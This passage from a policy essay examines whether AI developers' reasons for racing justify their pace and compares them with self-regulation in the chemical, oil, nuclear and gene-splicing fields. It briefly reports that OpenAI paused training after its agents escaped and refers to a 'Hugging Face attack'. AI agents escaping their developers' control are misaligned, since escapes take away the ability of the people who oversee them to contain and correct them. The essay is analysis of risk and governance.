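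The gap in computing power is much larger. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage and estimates that the safety rules proposed so far would reduce it by perhaps 1–2%. That is a good reply to anyone who opposes audits or testing because of China, but a weaker one to anyone who opposes slowing the pace of development, which would reduce the advantage more.

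Amodei has proposed that companies wait up to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. If each new model makes researchers 20% faster than the last, a company that waits the full 90 days loses about 18 days of progress per model (0.2 × 90). Four such models in a year would mean losing 72 days, which fits within a six-month lead. But if each model made researchers twice as fast, the company would lose 90 days per model, and two models would use up the whole lead. So a company with a six-month lead could follow the rule now and keep its lead, but this would become harder as recursive self-improvement speeds up, which is also when the rule would matter most.

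A lead in chips is easier to protect than a lead in models. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. If so, the worry about China is a better argument for strict export controls than for speed, and tighter controls would give American companies more time to be careful.

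Anthropic has at least acted on its worry about China when doing so was expensive. It gave up sales to Chinese-controlled companies and backed export controls that annoyed partners it depends on. thezvi notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting the controls, which makes it harder for the company to argue that it must hurry because of China.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, suspect that the argument about China is an excuse. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that people didn't talk about China when OpenAI began. In 2015 Altman was worried about Google. But Chinese AI was much weaker then, so the argument can be new and still be true. They also wrote that anyone who feared both AI and China would at least propose a treaty. That was a fair criticism in 2025, but Amodei has since proposed negotiating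 with China, and in September 2026 the White House agreed with Beijing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Companies can also make money from fear of China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, as Washington came to see AI as a contest, the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale, which prepares data for AI, won a $249 million defence deal.

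A pause that included China would fully answer the objection. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would support one if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). In November Amodei rejected one as both undesirable and infeasible. The two statements are compatible if he thinks no such agreement is possible, but that would not explain why he called a pause undesirable.

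### Was there anything useful to do with more time?

Amodei said he rejected a pause in 2023 because nobody knew how to use the time, since the models were too weak to misbehave in interesting ways. He has a point about technical research. A six-month pause in 2023 would have delayed the models of 2026 by about six months, but it would not have given researchers any longer to study them before the next generation arrived. If developers can pause only for a limited time, they should do it when models are dangerous enough to learn from.

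But researchers weren't the only people who needed time. Legislators had no law on advanced AI, few outside groups could test a model, and companies could have been fixing their own security, as Anthropic did in 2026. Amodei now says more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", and it would have been good in 2023 as well.

This is the only one of his reasons that, by his own account, no longer applies, since he thinks researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two. Anthropic's voluntary delay to pretraining is at least six weeks.

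### The benefits

Amodei has a personal reason for wanting AI soon, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. At Anthropic's stock market debut, he said that powerful AI working with people could "compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade", according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. If he is right, each year of delay will lead to deaths that AI could have helped prevent.

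If advanced AI would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, delaying it by a year would lead to 30 million deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points (30 million ÷ 8 billion). Even if AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be only 0.75 points. The threshold would change little if AI let people live for centuries, because extinction would take those extra centuries from everyone too.

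Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. If one in five such catastrophes meant extinction, the risk of extinction would be 2–5%. A delay that halved that risk would lower it by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, more than enough to justify waiting one or even two years. Given his estimate, the benefits of AI are a reason to build it eventually but not quickly.

Two things could change this calculation. A company that slows down alone may not reduce the risk at all, in which case the delay would lead to deaths without making anyone safer. So the argument from benefits depends on the argument that someone else would build the technology anyway. The delay may also lead to fewer deaths than the example assumes, because a company that postpones its next model can keep selling the current one. Researchers already use Claude for drug design and cancer genetics, and they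 could continue during the delay.

Amodei accepts this kind of tradeoff in at least one area. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block legitimate biologists. He told Calvin that this was particularly frustrating for him as a biologist, but that it was the right thing to do.

### Money

Critics think the companies are racing faster than these arguments justify, and that money explains the rest. Amodei partly agrees. As Quartz summarizes it, he argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the prize is too big to trust anyone in the race to slow down.

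Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 showed how much money the company and its people stood to gain. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion from the listing and a private sale, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the listing price, and still own about 10% of the company. Reuters valued their stakes at nearly $150 billion, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Thousands of other people, including many of the staff who would have to carry out a slowdown, are now millionaires on paper.

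However, the new shareholders can't order the company to speed up. The founders hold most of the votes, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says public shareholders have "zero voice" in how Anthropic is run. Anthropic's directors must also weigh its public-benefit purpose alongside shareholders' interests, which the prospectus warned could hurt the share price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Few chief executives have as much legal freedom to put safety before profit as Amodei does.

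Computing contracts put more pressure on Anthropic than its shareholders do. It owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of it, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. If the payments are spread evenly, that is $45–64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Without further growth, the contracts would take between two thirds and nearly all of its revenue.

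Anthropic also needs new models to keep its customers. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers would probably keep using older models if nobody offered better ones, but OpenAI or Google might offer them.

Still, Anthropic could afford to slow down for a while. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it raised the $107 billion. That would pay for more than three years of computing at the even rate, even with no sales. Larger payments in the early years would shorten this, and the company has other bills, but a six-month delay wouldn't bankrupt it. The danger is that Anthropic would lose its place near the front, which Amodei says it also needs to influence its rivals. That makes it hard to tell his strategic reasons from his commercial ones.

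His description of pacing suggests that he would slow down only partway. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, quotes him comparing AI's recent acceleration to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and can now go 200. Anthropic's answer, he said, is to drive at perhaps 90. That is still 50% faster than the car's original speed.

thezvi finds the filing less frank than Amodei's essays. He thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, was more struck by how much the company admitted, including that some of its own people worry about existential risk and that its ability to measure whether models are aligned may decline. Both descriptions are accurate, but a company that tells the public it will accept a slower pace should tell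 its investors so just as clearly.

OpenAI, by contrast, put off going public. On 12 September Altman said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be ill-advised to go public in 2026, as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. Without public shareholders, OpenAI has one less reason to put its next quarter's revenue first. But it probably gave up little by waiting. The company had raised $122 billion in March, and in August its chief financial officer told staff that it would go public in 2027, though she left open an earlier date, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). In June OpenAI had said that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, and it did not mention safety.

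Whether a company is publicly traded doesn't seem to explain much about why it stays in the race. OpenAI is private, Google and Meta have been public for years, and all three are racing. They all need to pay for enormous amounts of computing power and lose customers when a rival releases something better.

### Antitrust law and the Pentagon

Antitrust law is a real obstacle to an agreement between competitors to slow development, which is why Amodei wants the government's support for one. In September Altman thought the companies might be close to announcing such an agreement, but the White House accord they signed 17 days later doesn't commit them to slow down.

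But antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself, letting in evaluators, or supporting a law that would bind everyone. Semafor reported early in 2026 that Amodei and Hassabis had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Anthropic has since delayed a training run on its own, so a company can slow down alone for at least six weeks.

Governments can also push companies to take fewer precautions. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US military permission for all lawful uses of its models, because those would include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against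 it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan notes that the company warned investors of lasting damage to its reputation even if it wins.

Anthropic refused a powerful government in a dispute over how the military could use the company's existing models. Few companies in this field have taken a more obviously costly action. Nine months later Anthropic completed the largest share listing in history, which suggests that a frontier developer can refuse such a government and survive. But because the dispute was about existing models, we can learn little from it about whether the government would punish a company for developing new ones more slowly.

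Anthropic's dispute with the US government also complicates the argument about China, which assumes that democratic governments can be trusted with the most powerful AI. The company went to court because its own government punished it for ruling out mass surveillance. An American lead may still be better than a Chinese one, but Anthropic has learned that a lead alone doesn't secure the freedoms it wants to protect.

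### How people can talk themselves into it

People are good at finding arguments for what they already want to do, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. One sign of it is a conclusion that stays the same while the reasons change. Leaders said the rival to beat was Google in 2015, and now they say it is China. In 2023 they argued that a pause would be useless, and in 2026 they argue that more time would be useful but a pause is still undesirable. But Amodei has changed his mind about slowing down, even though his company's listing was only weeks away when he did.

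People also feel less responsible when many others share the responsibility. An engineer at OpenAI may think that the company would carry on if she quit, and that Google would carry on if OpenAI closed. Yudkowsky and Soares think this explains part of the race, but less than cynics believe. Musk is their clearest example. He said in June 2025 that he had been "dragging [his] feet" on AI and robots until he decided it would happen anyway, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

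Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on habit. Engineers generally design a bridge so that its chance of a serious failure in 50 years is below 1 in 100,000, while AI researchers cite a 10% or higher chance that humanity will end and keep working. They also think founders are overconfident, as people starting a new business usually are, and that many leaders understand the arguments that AI could cause extinction without feeling them. They suggest that someone who pictured their own friends dying wouldn't joke, as Altman did in 2015, about the great companies that will exist before AI ends the world.

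This is plausible, but it's a guess about what other people are thinking, and the two men have spent years arguing with those people. A belief can also be true even if someone has a bad motive for holding it. If the hurry adds nothing to the risk, the engineer at OpenAI is right, even if her belief is convenient.

### May a few people gamble for everyone?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine a taxi driver who comes to a rising bridge with a family in the back seat. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing them all. The driver asks the family whether he should try, and any sane passenger would say no. Häggström thinks the leaders of AI companies are in a worse position than the driver, because they would kill far more people if they failed, they don't know the odds, and they haven't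 asked the people they are putting at risk. He grants that they also have much more to offer than five minutes.

Some people do accept a risk of this kind. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI. He puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49% (0.98^35). At the pace OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models in mid-2026, that many releases would take less than two years.

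Altman has rejected much smaller risks than the ones Amodei describes. In September 2026 he called a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2030 "unacceptable", and The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* (2026) quotes him as saying the same of 8% or 6%. But he also said he didn't know how anyone could estimate the figure. A leader who can't measure a risk can't know that it is below his limit, and because Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, his argument makes that uncertainty a reason to hold back.

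The blogger Decker answers in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people put each other in danger all the time. Anyone who drives to work might run someone over, and anyone who goes outside might spread a disease. So it can't always be wrong to risk other people's lives without their permission.

He's right about that, but drivers follow rules that their fellow citizens can change by voting, and they need a licence and insurance. AI companies work under few such rules, and insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. A car crash also leaves other people alive to improve the rules, which an AI catastrophe might not.

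Häggström doesn't think every person on Earth should have a veto either, since that would block almost any large project. He wants collective consent, through elections in which voters understand the danger and candidates campaign on it. AI mattered in the 2026 American midterms, mainly because of data centres, but most people at risk can't vote in the United States.

Some of the people taking these risks may not want what the rest of humanity wants. Yudkowsky and Soares recount an argument in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. They also quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be so bad if humans weren't the final form of intelligent life. Few voters would let people with those views decide how much risk is acceptable.

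A ban would also impose a choice on people who never agreed to it, including patients who might have lived. That is a good reason to leave the decision to legislators, who can weigh the interests of both groups and change course later. Amodei says society "must have a say" in how people use AI, and he now wants governments to be able to block a model. A company that defends its right to build by citing benefits for everyone has much less excuse for spending money to defeat legislators who want to regulate it.

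## What have other hazardous industries done about dangers they knew of?

Competition, money and convenient arguments also kept people in older industries working on things they knew were dangerous. Some reduced the danger, while others wrote policies and changed little. Research on organisations helps explain how decent people can end up with policies that don't work.

### How good rules stop working

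In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described what researchers call decoupling, in which an organisation keeps its formal policy apart from its daily work. Customers, investors and regulators judge an organisation largely by what they can read about it, but following every written policy can be slow and expensive. So managers adopt the policy, keep its goals vague, avoid looking closely at the work and trust their staff to be sensible, none of which requires anyone to lie. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), give an example from the chemical industry, where companies promised "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could achieve by using less paper in its offices.

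If former insiders are right that OpenAI never fully delivered the computing power it pledged to its superalignment team in 2023, the pledge looks like decoupling, in which an organization adopts a formal commitment but doesn't carry it out in practice.

Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, described a different failure, the normalisation of deviance, in her 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger* launch. People depart slightly from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals to hold in hot gas, and the design allowed for no damage to them. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found some damage. They worked out that a seal could lose more material than that and still hold, so they accepted the risk. Over the next four years they found worse damage and accepted that too. On the night before the launch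 in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather, because cold stiffened the seals. Their managers overruled them, and a seal failed. Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, but that everyone's idea of an acceptable risk had shifted.

If NASA's engineers were right that about one launch in 100 would end in disaster, the agency still had a 79% chance of completing the 24 launches before *Challenger* without one (0.99^24). Those successes therefore gave its managers very little evidence about whether the engineers were right.

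*Changing Business as Usual*, by the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how BP left a known danger in place at its Texas City refinery. By 2002, old equipment there had caused "a number of serious releases". BP considered replacing it but decided not to, partly because of the cost. In 2005 an explosion involving that equipment killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP had also measured and rewarded the prevention of ordinary workplace injuries, which is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. An AI company could make the same mistake by counting how often its model refuses bad requests and paying less attention to what its agents do unprompted.

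So far, OpenAI has paused some training because of its agents' escapes and has not treated them as normal. It will be harder to keep pausing training if there are ten more escapes and none of them does much harm.

The US Navy dealt with this problem by dividing authority. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy limited the managers responsible for cost and schedule to designs approved by a separate technical authority. Another office checks compliance. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, the Navy had been losing a submarine to non-combat causes about every three years since 1915, but it had not lost one certified under the new system by the time the commission reported. OpenAI's safety group, by contrast, advises the chief executive, who makes the decision.

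### The chemical industry's voluntary code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish between companies. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, with ten principles and more than 100 management practices, and required every member to take part.

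Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a yearly report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently fell short, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

King and Lenox tested the programme using data on the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, had to report to the US government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 points among members.

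The evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker than the evidence that they did not improve faster. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the difference in relative performance was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the study. Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, so anyone who looked only at that total could have concluded that the programme was working.

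Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce routine emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Another method gave only 0.66, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Companies may have made more progress on accidents because an accident also damages the company that has it, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

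The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, made outside certification compulsory from 2005 and says about 1,200 facilities now undergo outside audits. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

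One possible reason is that the original codes required companies to have certain procedures but left the results to them, so an auditor could confirm that a plant had a programme for reducing waste even if its waste hardly fell. The auditors that AI companies must hire under the White House accord may have the same difficulty, since their job is to check that controls work as the company intended.

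Responsible Care does seem to have protected the industry's share prices. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured how other companies' shares moved in the five days after a chemical accident. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. After Bhopal it cost them about 1.1%, and once the programme existed the loss was negligible. Investors may have been right to relax if accidents were becoming rarer. But King and Lenox warn that a trade association can protect its members by changing how people see a problem without fixing it. Companies that no longer suffer from a rival's accident also have less reason to police that rival. A joint AI safety programme could calm investors and voters in the same way, whether or not it made the models safer.

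### What Exxon knew and said

Exxon's scientists understood the danger of its main product well. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists and found 16 projections of future warming, dating from 1977 to 2003. Ten of the 16 (63%) matched the warming that followed, or ten of 12 (83%) if each graph or table is counted once. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those of academic and government scientists.

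In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that people did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing the uncertainties in 2013.

At least two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, so readers may wish to treat their account of Exxon's motives with some caution. The projections are easier to trust because anyone can compare them with temperature records. Exxon published some of them, and five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed papers. But its executives contradicted the company's science where far more people would hear them.

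Exxon treated the danger of oil spills differently. In 1989 its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and the clean-up and settlements cost the company more than $3 billion. In 1992 it introduced a safety system covering everything from facility design to accident inquiries, and it reported no spills from its ships between 2006 and 2009. Tillerson told the oil spill commission in 2010 that "Safety is not proprietary". Exxon paid for its spill, whereas the harm from global warming will fall on people all over the world, much of it decades later.

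An AI catastrophe would also harm mostly outsiders, but AI executives and their families would be among the victims, perhaps within a few years. That gives the executives a personal reason for caution that Raymond lacked.

The other big difference is that Exxon's leaders played down a danger, while Amodei and Altman warn publicly about one. The nearest parallel in AI is much narrower. Anthropic's public statement in August 2026 about how much AI was speeding up its research was more reassuring than its private estimate.

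### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 frightened every company that owned a nuclear plant. Barnett and King quote the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as saying, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The companies founded INPO in December 1979 to inspect their own plants. They copied the Navy, and a retired admiral became INPO's first chief executive, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*.

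*Changing Business as Usual* describes how the inspections worked by 2010:

1. A team of about 20 visited each of the 66 sites every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only.
2. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where it also watched the operators in simulator exercises. Writing and reviewing the report took another week or two.
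3. INPO graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. A 5 meant shutting it down, though no plant had received one since the late 1980s.
4. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every plant's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

Bad grades also cost the plants' owners money, because the mutual company through which they insured each other charged more for the plants with the worst grades. The insurer would probably have stopped covering any owner that left INPO.

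A government regulator with the power to close plants backed this up. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees sleeping on the job. When the owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, the regulator ordered a shutdown. An industry panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO also persuaded companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

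The industry's rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), based on well over 100 interviews, presents INPO as a powerful force for change. But nobody can say exactly how much INPO contributed, because every company joined and the government was tightening its own rules at the same time. INPO kept its grades from the public. That probably made companies franker with the inspectors, but people who lived near a badly run plant could not find out its grade.

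Offshore drilling offers a cleaner test of whether the regulatory system matters. Between 2004 and 2009, workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. European regulators required companies to have a full safety management system. In the US, the industry's trade group, which both lobbied for the companies and wrote many of the safety standards, resisted a similar rule for years. One industry representative told the oil spill commission that the group's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". Weather, equipment and contractors also differ between the two regions, but those differences would have to be very large to explain a fourfold gap.

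### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

The biologists who developed gene splicing (recombinant DNA) acted before anyone had been hurt. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was combining DNA from different organisms. Colleagues persuaded him to hold off because he couldn't be certain his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. He then organised a conference on laboratory hazards in January 1973. Berg later recalled fears of new plagues and lasting environmental damage (*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 2004).

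In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California. Most were scientists, but company representatives, officials and 16 journalists also came, according to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025). They agreed to resume the work under strict rules, which required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

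Scientists appear to have kept to the seven-month pause without inspectors or fines. The feared plagues did not occur, and the government relaxed the rules within a few years. The episode is good evidence that researchers can agree to stop, but we can't tell from it whether stopping prevented a disaster.

The biologists also had advantages that AI developers lack. Few laboratories could do the work, and hardly anyone was making money from it yet. Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, started in 1976. Scientists also knew how to use the time to make the work safer, by weakening the bacteria and sealing the laboratories. AI researchers have no equally reliable way to contain a model that is better at hacking than the people guarding it.

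### Do AI companies meet the same conditions?

The table compares the four main cases.

| | Responsible Care | Exxon on climate | Nuclear inspections | Gene splicing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | The companies; outside auditors from 2005 | Nobody | Peers and a regulator | Other scientists, later their funders |
| Penalty | Expulsion, in theory | None for decades | Higher premiums, lost jobs, shutdown | Lost reputation, later lost grants |
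| Did one accident hurt everyone? | Yes, after Bhopal | No, the harm was gradual | Yes | It could have ended the research |
| Who had to act | About 180 companies | A worldwide industry | 26 companies by 2010 | A small field |
| Money at stake | A lot | A huge amount | A lot, but with little competition | Very little |

No single condition explains the results. Outside audits made no measurable difference to chemical plants, and the biologists paused without any. The nuclear companies are the only ones in the table that clearly kept up an expensive effort for decades, and they had inspections, penalties, shared exposure and a small group. We can't estimate how likely an industry is to restrain itself from four famous cases, because industries that quietly fixed a problem rarely become famous, and it is easy in hindsight to pick out conditions that seem to have mattered.

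AI companies' main advantage is that there are few of them to coordinate. Only six signed the White House accord, compared with 26 nuclear utilities. But American utilities, unlike AI companies, did not have to worry about losing customers to Chinese competitors.

METR has already reviewed both OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies have promised embedded evaluators. An AI version of INPO would have to work much faster, because a company that releases a model every four to six weeks would release 17 to 26 models between inspections two years apart. Borrowing inspectors from rivals would also be hard. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that oil executives worried about exposing proprietary techniques, and AI companies guard the designs of their models at least as closely. Independent groups such as METR are a better fit. Cost is no obstacle, because INPO's budget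 for 2010 was $99 million, which Anthropic took in about every 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

The biggest gap is in penalties. The accord has none, and no American regulator has clear authority to shut down a dangerous model the way the nuclear regulator shut down Peach Bottom. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King has since concluded that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation. Competitors can't easily punish each other, because antitrust law limits agreements to do so. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* makes the same point about oil companies and says that antitrust law was less of a worry for regulated utilities. Insurers could charge careless AI companies more for cover against incidents such as break-ins, but they might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

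AI companies are increasingly exposed to the consequences of one another's accidents. Lawsuits and voters have begun to target the industry as a whole, and Amodei thinks every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, which is close to what the nuclear executives concluded in 1979. But an AI company can still hope to gain customers from a rival's accident. Anthropic responded to OpenAI's August pause by pointing to its own guardrails, and the attack did not deter investors from buying its shares.

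AI companies differ most from these earlier cases in their commercial stakes. The biologists had almost nothing to sell, and government regulation kept nuclear utilities from competing as hard as most companies do. AI developers compete for the same customers and have enormous computing bills.

Timing may matter as much as any of these conditions. The reforms came after Bhopal, Three Mile Island, the *Thresher* and the *Exxon Valdez*, and among these cases only the biologists acted before a disaster. The worst harm that AI developers warn about hasn't happened, and if it did, it might leave nobody to make reforms. The Hugging Face attack could prompt reform as Three Mile Island did, since both were serious accidents that frightened people without killing them. The nuclear companies founded INPO nine months after their accident, and the AI companies promised to hire auditors within six months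 of theirs, so the AI companies are not slow by comparison. But INPO took a few more years to set up its own inspections, and more than eight to help force out a company's management. AI companies may have less time, since OpenAI expects recursive self-improvement by March 2028.
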